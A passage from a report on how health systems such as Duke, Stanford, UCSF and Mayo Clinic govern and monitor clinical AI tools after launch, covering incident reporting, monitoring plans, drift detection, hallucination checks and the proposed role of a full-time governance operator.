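The silent period should be longer for rarer conditions. In the invented hospital, with ten sepsis cases a day, a month yields 300 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. For a condition that occurs once a week, six months yields only 26 cases and a margin of about 15 points. Checking whether the tool works equally well for different groups of patients takes longer still, because each group has fewer cases.

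Silent evaluation cannot show how clinicians will respond to a tool. It could not have revealed, for example, how often UW Health's clinicians would dismiss the opioid screener's alerts. Duke's third phase can reveal such problems because a few users get the tool before everyone else does.

If silent evaluation shows that a tool works worse for one ethnic group, the team has little tested guidance on how to respond. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in healthcare algorithms. Most reported success, but none took place in live care, and all the methods were for use during development. The search ended in November 2022, so newer work may have filled part of the gap. The safest course is probably to send the model back to development and then repeat the silent evaluation.

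### The fast track

Duke also has a fast track with three checkpoints, described in draft documents from May 2024. The drafts don't specify which tools qualify or how the checkpoints correspond to the four phases, but the order of the checkpoints is fairly clear from the evidence at each one.

For Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), the team tests the tool on past records against a "baseline truth", an agreed definition of the right answer. For sepsis, this might be the diagnosis two doctors reach after reading the chart. Clinicians also check the tool on a small, representative group of patients. The team describes how the tool will change care, what clinicians will do with each output and why the chosen threshold suits Duke. The team also weighs the benefits against the likely effects of false alarms, missed cases and invented output.

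The requirements vary with the type of tool. For a product from outside Duke, the team supplies published evidence and a plan for local validation. For a rule-based tool, it supplies every input and its weight. For a machine learning model, whose vendor might refuse to disclose those details, Duke accepts a summary from the vendor.

Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) comes before clinical use and calls for results from prospective data, collected as care happens. The team also assesses the flow and quality of the data and how much is missing, and prepares training materials and a fact sheet for users to consult. Its monitoring plan lists the measures and the reasons for choosing them, how often to check them, and the criteria for updating or retiring the tool. Agreeing on those criteria before launch makes it harder for an enthusiastic owner to explain away poor results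 later.

After launch, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for another small chart review, an updated registration form, and a current monitoring report on performance, clinical effects and uptake. This is better than a one-off approval because the team has to return with results from live use.

The fast track is still demanding, but the documents describe their lists as "potential supportive evidence", which suggests that reviewers can accept less. Reviewers can also ask for more, including a protocol approved by the research ethics board. The small chart reviews are the weakest part, and could easily be as imprecise as UW Health's local validation of the opioid screener.

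### From 52 models to about 80 products

Bedoya and colleagues reported that Duke was managing 52 models in 2022. Writers on AI governance still repeat that number, though it is more than four years old. The most recent public figure appears to be from April 2025, when *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025) reported that Duke was investing in roughly 80 AI products.

The two figures count different sets of tools, so comparing them does not show how much the registry has grown. The registry covers rule-based tools that are not usually called AI products, while the 80 products may include administrative software that has no effect on care. Duke Health's description of the programme mentions the registry but does not give its size, so the number of registered tools in late 2026 is unknown.

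Duke's use of AI is still expanding. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the institute was rolling out an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. This expansion would not increase a count of tools, but a fault in the agent could now affect callers at eight sites.

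Duke has tried to keep the work manageable by combining processes. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer, told Wicklund that AI governance began separately from technology governance and soon merged with it. By October 2025 Duke had a single intake for technology decisions, and tools that involved AI received extra oversight throughout their lifetime, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). A single intake can catch an AI product even if the department requesting it thinks of it as ordinary software.

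Poon also said that Duke does not ask for "a mountain of evidence up front" and wants to "fail often and fail fast". Economou sounded stricter in an interview with Hujber in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, saying that if it is unclear whether a tool helps without introducing errors, "we do not move forward". The two positions are compatible if Duke asks for modest evidence before a silent trial and much more before general use. But failing fast protects patients only if someone notices the failure and stops the tool.

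### One incident, from report to repair

Suppose the invented sepsis alert runs at Duke, and a nurse notices that it never fired for a patient who received antibiotics hours late. The steps below follow Duke's procedure as Joyce and colleagues described it in March 2026.

The nurse files a report in the Safety Reporting System, which staff use for all patient safety events, and flags it as involving AI. There is no separate AI form. Because of the flag, an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the health system's usual review of the event. They work with the alert's clinical owner and its model owner, Duke's term for a technical owner.

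Together they look for the root cause, the fault that made the event possible. The nurse knows only that the alert didn't fire. The model owner can see that the software has been filling in lactate values, and the clinical owner can judge how much that matters for patients. With luck, they can trace the late treatment to the laboratory's new code.

The clinical reviewer then records the event, its severity, the root cause, the steps to reduce the risk and the potential for harm. The record covers near misses too. The two owners fix the problem, which might mean pointing the software to the new code and asking nurses to check lactate results themselves until the software works again. Staff escalate severe events to the leaders of AI governance.

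| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Report the event | Usually a user of the tool or a patient relations employee |
| Investigate | AI clinical reviewer, central monitor, clinical owner and model owner, within the usual safety review |
| Write the record | AI clinical reviewer |
| Carry out the repair | Clinical owner and model owner |
| Receive severe cases | Leaders of AI governance |
| Decide whether to suspend the tool | Joyce and colleagues do not name anyone |

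Duke sensibly has someone other than the tool's owners write the record. The owners know the tool best and need to help investigate it, but they also have reasons to blame the laboratory or the nurse.

The lack of a named decision-maker is a more serious problem. Joyce and colleagues advise naming one, and Duke's own policy may do so, but in their account severe events go to governance leaders "as needed" and "in a timely fashion", with no deadline. It is also unclear who confirms that a repair has worked.

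Staff can also raise concerns that are not safety events, such as a confusing screen, an alert that arrives at the wrong point in a nurse's work, or signs of unfairness. These go into a central issue repository, where the clinical reviewer also enters safety events so that governance staff can see both together. This is useful because the two are not always distinct. Too many alerts is a usability problem, for example, but it can become a safety problem if a nurse ignores an important one.

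Dashboards then show leaders the frequency, severity and type of problems, broken down by tool and location. Duke normalises the counts, although Joyce and colleagues do not say by what. Some adjustment is essential because ten events in 1,000 uses of a tool are far more worrying than ten in 100,000. The breakdown by location could also help to explain a fault. If sepsis reports rose at only one hospital, its laboratory would be an obvious place to look.

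### When nobody uses the flag

The procedure starts only if someone realises that AI was involved, and missing AI labels at the US Department of Veterans Affairs make people there less likely to realise it. Duke tries to make this easier for users by training them, before they start using a tool, on its known risks and how to report problems.

The dashboard counts depend on how often staff recognise and flag AI's part in safety events. Suppose AI contributes to 100 events that staff report in a year. Staff recognise its part in half of them and flag 60% of those, so the dashboard shows 30 events. If better training raises recognition to 80% the next year and nothing else changes, the dashboard shows 48. Leaders would see a 60% increase even though the tools were no more dangerous. Similarly, a tool might have no flagged events because it is safe or because its users don't know it exists.

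Flags also work better for some faults than for others. If a note-writing tool invents a drug allergy, the doctor can see the mistake and knows where it came from. If an alert fails to fire, nothing appears on the screen for the doctor to flag.

Joyce and colleagues describe some ways to rely less on the person reporting. Some health systems require governance staff or an AI specialist to review every safety report that might involve a clinical AI tool. Hospitals can also add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to a tool so users can question an odd result without filing a report. Duke's safety staff could also check its registry for tools running on the ward where an event took place, and might then spot the sepsis alert's involvement without the nurse's help.

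### Separate teams for deployment and governance

Joyce and colleagues recommend separate deployment and governance teams, starting well before any incident. The deployment team, which includes the clinical and technical owners, documents the tool's risks, tests it locally, proposes safeguards and writes the monitoring plan. The governance team decides what else it needs to know about the tool, reviews the answers and can propose changes. It then reports to the organisation's main governance body.

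The white paper says little about why the teams should be separate, but one reason is that people who promote a tool want it to succeed. If a doctor who has spent a year promoting a sepsis alert also chooses how to measure it, sensitivity across the whole hospital may seem the natural choice, even though the alert performs badly in intensive care. An outsider is more likely to ask for the intensive care figures. According to Duke Health's *Publications*, *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Lin, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) includes independent review among its recommended practices for local oversight.

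Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that some health systems put governance staff on the deployment team. A small hospital may have only one person who understands a tool well enough to challenge it, but someone from its quality department could perhaps review the plan. That reviewer might miss a technical flaw but could still ask what happens when the tool stops working.

The recommendation is also looser after launch. Joyce and colleagues let health systems choose which of the two teams monitors the tool and investigates safety events, as long as they make the responsibility clear. A hospital could follow this advice and still have the deployment team assess its own results. Duke's incident procedure is stricter because it includes two people from governance.

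Separation is harder to achieve among senior leaders. Duke Health named Poon chair of the ABCDS Oversight Committee in 2026, and Poon is also the executive who explains Duke's investment in AI to the press. Two separate teams are less independent if they answer to the same executive. Poon's dual role does not show that the committee is lenient, and a chair with authority over technology may find it easier to get a faulty tool switched off.

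### Tools that nobody declares

Compulsory registration has the same weakness as the flag because both depend on people to come forward. Duke AI Health promotes the benefits of registering, such as clear ownership and better alignment with the FDA's processes. It mentions no penalty for failing to register and no search for unregistered tools.

The single intake should catch most purchases, but it is less likely to catch AI features added in updates and cannot catch shadow AI. Someone has to look for these, which is one reason the proposal for a full-time governance operator includes enforcing registration in the job.

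Language models create a further difficulty because staff can use a registered tool for an unregistered purpose. If Duke approves a model for summarising referral letters and a doctor asks it to suggest a dose, the registry entry is still accurate, but nobody has tested that use. Joyce and colleagues want the deployment team to define the range of uses for a general-purpose tool and assess its safety across that range. They recommend tracking how people use it after launch, retraining those who misuse it and removing access in serious cases.

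Compulsory registration is useful even when the registry is incomplete, because managers who find an unregistered algorithm have clear grounds to stop its use until someone takes responsibility for it. Where registration is voluntary, they would first have to argue that the tool was unsafe.

### Results that Duke has not published

Duke does not appear to have published figures on how many events the AI flag has caught or how many tools it has withdrawn. No paper description on Duke Health's publications page mentions such results. On that page, Duke credits a guide to the programme's evaluation criteria with improving the safety, effectiveness and fairness of algorithms, but gives no numbers. UW Health, by comparison, has published the number of tools it has retired.

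Duke researchers publish faults that they find in studies. One evaluation of a language model that drafts replies to patients found that it did well on tone and readability but left gaps in its answers. This does not show whether the incident procedure works, because the researchers found the gaps by testing the model rather than from a nurse's report.

Duke may have a legal reason for not publishing its event counts. Joyce and colleagues urge policymakers to consider liability protections, because the law can discourage hospitals from reporting AI-related safety events openly. Still, Duke's dashboards already count events by tool and severity, and publishing even yearly totals, without naming the tools, would show whether staff use the flag.

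It is also unclear how closely Duke watches tools between checkpoints. In June 2025 Michael Pencina, then Duke Health's chief data scientist, told Axios that "we really need to build a good post-market monitoring system" with continuous checks on tools in use (*Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting*, 2025). The plan was to introduce a monitoring framework at Duke first. *AEGIS*, which presents an automated monitoring system, classes Duke's approach as periodic human review and describes Duke's method of detecting drift as "not specified". Its developers had an interest in contrasting their system with Duke's approach, and Duke's fast-track drafts do call for measures of data quality and a stated monitoring frequency. If staff run those checks only quarterly, a nurse may well report the late treatment before the checks reveal the lactate fault.

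## Monitoring plans and central monitoring at Stanford and UCSF

Stanford Health Care, a university health system in California, uses monitoring plans to oversee AI tools after launch. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying framework, which covers both predictive and generative AI. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if the results change and what that person should do. The plans are meant to help Stanford decide whether to update, modify or retire a tool.

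Monitoring is the last stage of Stanford's Responsible AI Lifecycle, set up in 2023. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lifecycle sorts tools by risk and governs how staff propose, evaluate and validate them. The paper does not mention compulsory registration like Duke's.

### The three parts of a plan

Keyes and colleagues divide monitoring into three parts:

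- System integrity is whether the tool runs properly. Staff look for downtime, errors and unintended effects of changes in the surrounding IT systems.
- Performance is whether the tool's output stays accurate as medical practice and patient data change.
- Impact is whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

Here is how a plan might look for the invented hospital's sepsis alert. The limits are invented too.

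| Part | Measure | Review | Limit | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of patients with no lactate value | Daily, by software | Twice the usual share | Technical owner | Find the cause that day and warn the wards |
| Performance | Sensitivity over the past eight weeks | Weekly | Five points below launch | Technical owner | Examine missed cases, then repair or retrain |
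| Impact | Time from alert to antibiotics | Monthly | 30 minutes longer than at launch | Clinical owner | Check who receives the alerts and how they respond |

The three parts detect different faults. System integrity monitoring detects the new lactate code, and performance monitoring detects concept drift. If the alert goes to a phone that nobody carries at night, only the impact measure gets worse.

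Agreeing on the limits can be difficult. Keyes and colleagues warn that a hospital's departments often have conflicting priorities and different definitions of success. A ward might want fewer alerts, for example, while the quality department wants fewer missed cases.

### An alert against unnecessary blood tests

One of Stanford's predictive tools is designed to reduce repeated blood tests. Doctors often repeat tests on inpatients even when the results are unlikely to be useful, which burdens patients and raises costs (Liang, 2025, *SmartAlert*). When the tool predicts that a result will stay stable, an alert interrupts the doctor and suggests stopping the tests.

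Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues measured the model's accuracy separately from the alert's effect on doctors. The model's predictions of a stable result were correct 87% of the time (its positive predictive value). The share of cases with a new blood count within 28 hours of the alert fell from 66% to 47%.

A hospital needs both figures. The model could remain 87% accurate without preventing any tests if doctors ignored the alert. If accuracy fell and doctors kept following the alert, they would cancel tests that patients needed, and the impact figure would still look good.

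As with early treatment for sepsis, acting on the alert removes evidence about its accuracy, because nobody learns whether a cancelled test would have given a stable result. Stanford randomised the alert's introduction, and a hospital could solve this problem by continuing to withhold the alert in a small random share of cases and using those test results to check the model. It would still have to decide how far the 87% could fall before switching the alert off.

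### A hospice screen that uses a language model

Stanford built its own system, ChatEHR, to connect language models to patients' records. Clinicians can ask questions about a record in a chat window, or the system can run an automation, which applies fixed instructions to fixed types of data. Shah and colleagues report that Stanford had seven automations in routine use and monitored all of them. Some had no performance figure because they began before Stanford consistently recorded clinicians' feedback.

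One automation looks for inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care, which is care for people near the end of life. Staff monitor it in several ways:

- For system integrity, they log errors, response times and the number of records processed. From time to time they also extract some test patients' records again and compare them with the originals.
- For performance, they track how often clinicians agree that a patient the tool flagged is suitable or may become so. The figure was 81%. They also keep a benchmark, a set of cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and rerun it whenever the language model changes.
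- For impact, they track what happens next. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed, 20% got a referral to inpatient hospice care.

In the conference talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025) describes the follow-up for a similar tool that recommends specialist appointments. If clinicians disagree with the tool more often over time, the data science team looks for a cause, such as a change in how staff write notes, and may adjust the model's instructions. Keyes gives no threshold for how much disagreement prompts this follow-up.

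No single agreement target would suit every tool. The hospice screen would be of little use at 10% agreement, but that is the target for Stanford's surgical infection screen. The infection screen is meant to miss as few infections as possible, even if most of the patients it flags don't have one.

Agreement can also stay high while the tool misses more patients. Suppose 100 inpatients are suitable for hospice care. The tool flags 100 people and clinicians agree about 81, so it misses 19 suitable patients. After a change in note-writing, it flags only 50 and clinicians agree about 40. Agreement falls only from 81% to 80%, but the tool now misses 60 suitable patients. A count of flags would reveal the problem, but the benchmark might not, because its older records use the old style of note.

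The 20% referral rate is also hard to interpret, because it could fall if the tool got worse, if more families declined hospice care, or if fewer places were available.

### Why open-ended chat is harder to score

A benchmark works for an automation because the task is known in advance, but clinicians can ask anything in the chat window. Shah and colleagues sorted the clinicians' questions into 849 groups of medical tasks, far more than Stanford could write benchmarks for. User ratings do not make up for the missing benchmarks, since only about 5% of users gave any.

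Stanford checks summaries for particular kinds of error. Software splits each summary into separate claims, and a language model checks each claim against the patient's record. For example, "The patient came to the neurology clinic for a headache" contains at least two claims: that the patient had a headache and that they went to the neurology clinic.

Shah and colleagues applied this method to 719 summaries from September to December 2025. They found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted the record) per summary. Half of the summaries contained no more than one error of either kind. The combined average of 2.33 errors per summary was slightly lower than the 2.49 in a pilot that July.

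These averages are useful for comparing versions, but they are a poor measure of danger because a wrong appointment date counts as much as a wrong diagnosis. The method also checks only what a summary contains, so a summary that leaves out a serious allergy could get a perfect score.

Still, Keyes reports that the team recommended replacing one older model, GPT-4o mini, after the checks showed that it had a much higher hallucination rate than the others in ChatEHR.

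Using one language model to check another creates a second tool to monitor. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automatic scorers, recommends that hospitals track which version of a scorer they use, watch it for drift and revalidate it periodically. Otherwise a new version of the scorer could make ChatEHR appear to improve when ChatEHR had not changed.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI. It calls for developers to track drift and stability, and for the organisations using a product to monitor its safety in practice. Stanford has to do both for ChatEHR because it built the tool and uses it.

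### How UCSF agreed on its measures

A monitoring plan can miss problems if it uses the wrong measures. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual test of how well it ranked patients by risk, but when an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, the committee learned that most were wrong.

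The IMPACC programme at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) monitors AI throughout the health system for effectiveness, safety and bias. A panel chooses the measures. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how staff developed the process using an AI note-writing tool.

They first collected measures from published studies and sorted them under a framework that builds on federal guidance. A panel of AI officers, informatics specialists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and could suggest others. This was a modified Delphi method, a structured way of reaching agreement among experts. Measures advanced if they scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility.

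Smaller groups then worked out which notes to sample, where the data would come from and how to analyse them. The full group reviewed the results before UCSF introduced the measures across the system.

The feasibility score keeps the list practical but can exclude the most important measures. A measure that scores 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility fails, while one that scores 7 and 5 passes. A measure of omissions from notes could easily fail this way, because finding them takes so much work. UCSF calls the result an initial set, so it could add harder measures later. Keeping a list of the important measures that failed would help prevent anyone from assuming the programme covers them.

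UCSF offers the measures on request. It does not say who receives the monitoring results, who must act on them, or whether a tool must be registered before use.

### A responder for each tool or a central team

A responder who works with a tool can often explain a change in its figures. If agreement with a hospice screen drops, for example, a palliative care doctor may know that a new colleague applies stricter criteria. A central team would see only the drop, but it can more easily notice a fault that affects several tools, such as a database failure, and it can cover for people who are away.

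Stanford combines the two approaches. Its monitoring plans specify who must act, while data scientists in the IT department support many tools. It has a chief data scientist but, by choice, no chief AI officer. Christopher Sharp, the chief medical information officer, explained why in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026): "It's not one person's job to make AI work." Sharing responsibility is reasonable for deciding how to use AI, but one person still needs the authority to stop a failing alert.

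IHI reports that some organisations give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. One of them would still need the final say.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has designed a central monitoring system for responders in different departments. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes its dashboards, which have a page for each model. The designers found it challenging to help teams across the health system track and respond to problems. A central team also needs to know whether anyone has read the warnings it sends.

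### How far rules can replace judgement

Stanford's data scientists have to judge whether a rise in disagreement matters. Dolin and colleagues want formal statistical tests to make such decisions less subjective. *AEGIS*, from researchers at Karolinska Institutet and other Swedish institutions, goes further and turns test results into decisions automatically.

AEGIS takes in new data in batches and retrains the model. It then decides whether the retrained model may replace the old one and, separately, whether the model in use is at risk.

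To look for drift, AEGIS applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each input. Let F(x) be the share of patients whose value is x or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the new batch and the reference data:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

For example, if 30% of earlier patients but 50% of new ones had a lactate of 1.0 or lower, the gap at that point would be 20 percentage points. The sepsis version tests 34 inputs, so it uses a stricter threshold for each one to limit false alarms. With an overall limit of 5%, each test would need a p-value below 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. The drift score runs from 0 to 1, and the published scores match the share of inputs that changed (0.412, for instance, is 14 out of 34).

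The sepsis version used these limits:

| Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| REJECT | Sensitivity below 65% |
| CLINICAL REVIEW | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference |
| CONDITIONAL APPROVAL | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| APPROVE | The retrained model passes the checks |
| ALARM, issued separately | Signs that the model in use is at risk, including a drift score above 0.90 |

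Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alert correctly stays silent.

The researchers tested AEGIS on a public sepsis dataset, using a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. The first six rounds used ordinary data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every model. They then designed rounds to produce the other results. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, and contaminated training data led to clinical review. In the last round, they corrupted 25,000 records. The model's sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS issued both REJECT and ALARM.

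The model that went to clinical review had a sensitivity of 70.2%, 2.1 points below the reference. In the next round, sensitivity fell to 69.7%, but AEGIS approved the model and recorded every check as passed. Under the 1.5-point limit, that model apparently should have gone to review too.

In the same round, AEGIS issued an ALARM because the incoming data had changed drastically. The researchers treat an approval combined with an ALARM as a reason to introduce the new model sooner. That seems risky, because AEGIS had approved the model on the fixed test patients, whose data had not changed. Someone should first check how the model performs on the new data.

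These rounds mainly show that the software follows its rules. A separate test on real differences between the two hospitals is better evidence that it can detect drift. With a limit of 0.30, the software raised no false alarms on batches from the first hospital and detected every batch of at least 500 patients from the second. A hospital would need two and a half days to collect 500 patients at 200 a day, or 25 days at 20 a day.

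But the score would probably miss the lactate fault. At least 11 of the 34 inputs must change before the score reaches 0.30, and one faulty laboratory code might affect only one or two. A hospital could add a separate limit for each important input, though someone would have to decide which inputs are important.

The researchers call AEGIS a proof of concept, not a clinical evaluation. It detects covariate shift but not concept drift. The limits it uses are examples, and a hospital would need a formal hazard analysis to set real ones.

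### A changed laboratory code at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic had a real fault similar to the invented one. In 2018 it introduced Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care (relief and support during serious illness). *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the team monitored the model.

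The team had no confirmed outcomes to compare with the predictions, so it monitored the spread of risk scores, the model's 126 inputs and the amount of missing data. Staff noticed a gradual fall in tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The laboratory had adopted a new code that was not in the model's training data. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the existing input. According to the error log, the repair shifted the model's scores. People monitoring a tool therefore need to know about repairs as well as faults.

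The team ranked inputs by their importance to the model, which helped staff decide what to investigate first. Even so, Faust notes that one person might dismiss a 5% shift while another might want to act on it immediately. The team discussed such cases by email. Faust doubts that setting a fixed limit for every input is practical when a model has so many.

Mayo did use fixed rules for warning clinicians. Blue meant the tool was working normally, and green meant a minor change to its layout. Yellow meant performance might be worse, for instance because the scores were a day old, and that clinicians should use their discretion. Red meant a serious error, such as a completely missing input, and that clinicians should stop using the tool. This division is sensible because the meaning of a shift depends on its context, but clinicians need a clear instruction.

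### What "continuous" usually means

ChatEHR's monitoring, which Shah and colleagues describe as continuous, runs on several timetables. Software logs errors with every request, staff rerun benchmarks when a language model changes, and the hallucination report that Keyes presented covered a month. At Mayo, the model ran about 80,000 times a day, but people checked the dashboard only on Mondays and Thursdays. If a fault began at a random time, just under two days would pass on average before someone looked.

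In practice, "continuous" monitoring often means that software collects data all the time and runs checks on a schedule. Small samples, late outcomes and false alarms are good reasons not to test accuracy constantly, but some faults, such as a missing data feed, justify immediate warnings. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) argues that real-time monitoring can fill important gaps in radiology, where most AI tools in use lack robust performance monitoring.

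Scheduled checks are still an improvement on common practice. An informatics leader interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that their hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to "just check it once a year". IHI reports that most organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

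### The cost in staff time

Mayo's account gives one of the few detailed estimates of the time routine monitoring takes. Four people took turns monitoring Control Tower for a month at a time, and each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. Two checks a week would take 9 to 17 hours a year. Forty similar tools would take about 350 to 700 hours a year, or between a sixth and a third of a full-time job.

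That covers normal operation but excludes investigations, repairs and the six months it took to build the monitoring platform. Faust's sample of errors includes failed databases, an unannounced server restart and a problem after an update to the health records system. Retraining took more time, and the team kept the model's developer off the monitoring rota to do it.

Generative tools add the cost of clinicians' judgement. Keyes gives the example of a benchmark with 100 patients. If Stanford made one for each of its seven automations and a doctor spent ten minutes on each patient, the work would take about 117 hours. At the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for physicians' time, that comes to $14,000, and a second opinion on every case would double it. Keyes warns that clinicians' labelling costs more than people expect. By comparison, the language models behind the chat window cost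 about $1,500 a month.

Stanford reduces this burden by asking clinicians for feedback as they use a tool, but the feedback still takes clinicians' time. If they spend one minute on each of 50 flagged patients a day, that adds up to about 300 hours a year.

Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised its cost by 20%. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that health systems with limited resources find monitoring especially hard to afford. A small hospital might reasonably start with automatic checks for missing data and failed connections. These checks don't require clinicians to label cases, and they would have caught the troponin fault.

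## The proposal for a full-time governance operator

Automatic checks help only if someone reads the warnings and gets the fault repaired. Mayo Clinic shared this work among four people. The Health Management Academy, a membership organisation that advises American health systems, proposes making it one person's full-time job. *When the Governance Committee Is No Longer Enough* (February 2026) argues that a committee now needs such a governance operator working alongside it.

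### Two complaints about committees

The Academy's first complaint is that committees review tools too slowly. If a clinical team wants to start using a note-writing tool next week and the committee doesn't meet until the end of the month, either the tool goes live without a review or the team has to wait. The Academy counts both as failures.

A two-week wait is reasonable if the review finds something, and steps other than the committee meeting can also delay a tool. UW Health's opioid screener waited six months for cybersecurity checks. An operator could shorten the wait for a meeting only if allowed to approve low-risk tools alone. Otherwise, the operator would be preparing papers for the same meeting. The complaint is stronger for vendor updates, which can change a tool already in use without anyone submitting a proposal to a committee.

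The other complaint is that a monthly meeting won't catch an imaging tool that works less well for some groups of patients, or a note-writing tool that invents clinical details. That is true of the meeting itself, but some committees delegate monitoring to other people, as UW Health does with its subcommittees. Differences between groups of patients also take so long to show that daily checks may not reveal them much sooner than monthly ones.

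### The operator's five duties

The Academy wants the operator to:

1. keep the AI inventory and enforce a rule that no tool goes live without registration;
2. coordinate validation reviews and make sure that local testing happens before deployment;
3. monitor tools continuously for drift, bias and falling performance;
4. manage escalation after an incident, which means knowing whom to call and when;
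5. vet vendors and oversee the contracts for AI that the organisation buys.

The proposal is attractive because it brings different pieces of information to one person. In the invented sepsis case, the inventory lists lactate among the alert's inputs, the monitoring software counts missing lactate values, and a nurse reports late treatment. If three departments each hold one of these facts, nobody may connect them. An operator who has all three has a good chance of finding the fault in an afternoon.

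The registration rule would also strengthen an arrangement like Duke's, which relies on people to report their tools. An operator has time to compare the inventory with purchasing records and ask about anything missing. But the operator can block an unregistered launch only if the IT department refuses to connect the tool, which wouldn't stop a doctor from using a chatbot on a personal phone.

According to the Academy, people in these jobs rarely work inside AI or engineering teams. Most report to the head of data and analytics, risk and compliance, or legal and privacy, with secondary reporting lines to clinical and product leaders. They have backgrounds in risk, compliance, privacy, quality, safety or analytics. This keeps them somewhat separate from the people who build and promote the tools, which Joyce and colleagues also recommend for governance teams.

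The disadvantage is that the operator may lack technical skill. A former privacy officer may run the inventory and the vendor contracts very well but not know whether a five-point fall in sensitivity is due to a fault or to chance. Most operators would need help with the third duty from data scientists who work for someone else.

### What fifteen profiles can show

The Academy scanned 15 LinkedIn profiles and job postings to find out what these people do. Some came from other regulated industries, and the article does not give the number from health systems. The scan is reasonable evidence that such posts exist, but not of how common they are, because the Academy went looking for them. The profiles are also people's own accounts of their jobs, and the postings describe what employers hope for.

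The Academy compiled the five duties from its own research and from guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the AMA, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The duties are therefore a recommendation, and it is unclear how many of the people in the scan perform all five.

The article gives no evidence that operators reduce harm. The Health Management Academy writes that the organisations "getting this right" paid for an operator, but it doesn't name them or give any measure of what they got right. A useful test would compare the time from fault to repair before and after a health system appointed an operator. The Academy was in a good position to ask about this, because its staff interviewed more than 100 health care leaders over six months for its earlier research, *Five Lessons for Structured, Impactful AI Governance*.

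The Academy sells advice on AI governance, so it gains if health systems feel they are behind. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and it openly reports the awkward finding that the authority attached to these posts "varies wildly".

### People who hold such posts

Some job titles closely match the proposal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI Governance in an Era of Constant Change* (2026), a September conference session, listed speakers including Mayo Clinic's director of AI governance operations and an AI governance lead from SUNY Upstate Medical in New York. Job titles give little information about duties, but UCSF has published much more detail.

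UCSF's *AI Oversight and Policy Lead* (2025) advertised a full-time job running the daily business of the health system's AI oversight committee. The lead would ensure that evaluation and monitoring met UCSF's standards, but the posting doesn't mention any power to stop a tool. Applicants needed seven years of programme management and extensive knowledge of AI regulation. An understanding of electronic health records was preferred but not required. The salary was between $128,600 and $192,900.

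Other people at UCSF do the rest of the operator's work. UCSF's *Sara Murray, MD, MAS* describes Murray's role as chief health AI officer, the executive in charge of the programme. Murray's team builds the governance processes, evaluates commercial tools before the health system uses them, and develops new models. UCSF's *Health AI Program Supervisor* advertised another governance post, a supervisor of staff who reports to Murray. Healthcare Innovation's *UCSF Creates Executive Director of AI Monitoring in Clinical Care Role* reported that Yazdany would continuously evaluate tools in use. Yazdany also heads a hospital's rheumatology division and co-directs a lupus clinic.

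UCSF has therefore spread the five duties over at least four posts. The full-time policy lead has time for the work but no stated authority, and Murray and Yazdany, who are more senior, have other jobs. A smaller health system would have fewer tools to oversee but would need much the same mix of skills.

Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, makes the best argument for having one accountable executive. In Siwicki's *Accountability for all artificial intelligence used by a health system*, he says that staff in many health systems each understand part of an AI-driven process, but no one person is clearly accountable for it. Singh directs the data scientists who build tools in-house, such as a ten-day forecast of how many admitted patients will be waiting in the emergency department for a bed. The team can also check vendors' products independently. Without such evaluation,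 Singh warns, a health system keeps adding tools and then struggles to decide which ones to turn off. The interview includes no figures for faults found or tools removed, and no information about who decides to turn a tool off.

Some executives are responsible for both expanding and overseeing AI. Sutter Health's *Ashley Beecy, MD* describes a chief AI officer, a cardiologist by training, who leads strategy, governance and deployment. Inova's *Aaron Bryant* describes an assistant vice president who designed the health system's governance framework and founded its AI product management group. As with Eric Poon's two roles at Duke, combining the jobs may speed up repairs but make oversight less independent. Most of the operators in the Academy's scan are more independent because they report to other departments.

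None of these health systems appears to have published evidence that the post itself led staff to find faults sooner.

### Watching around the clock

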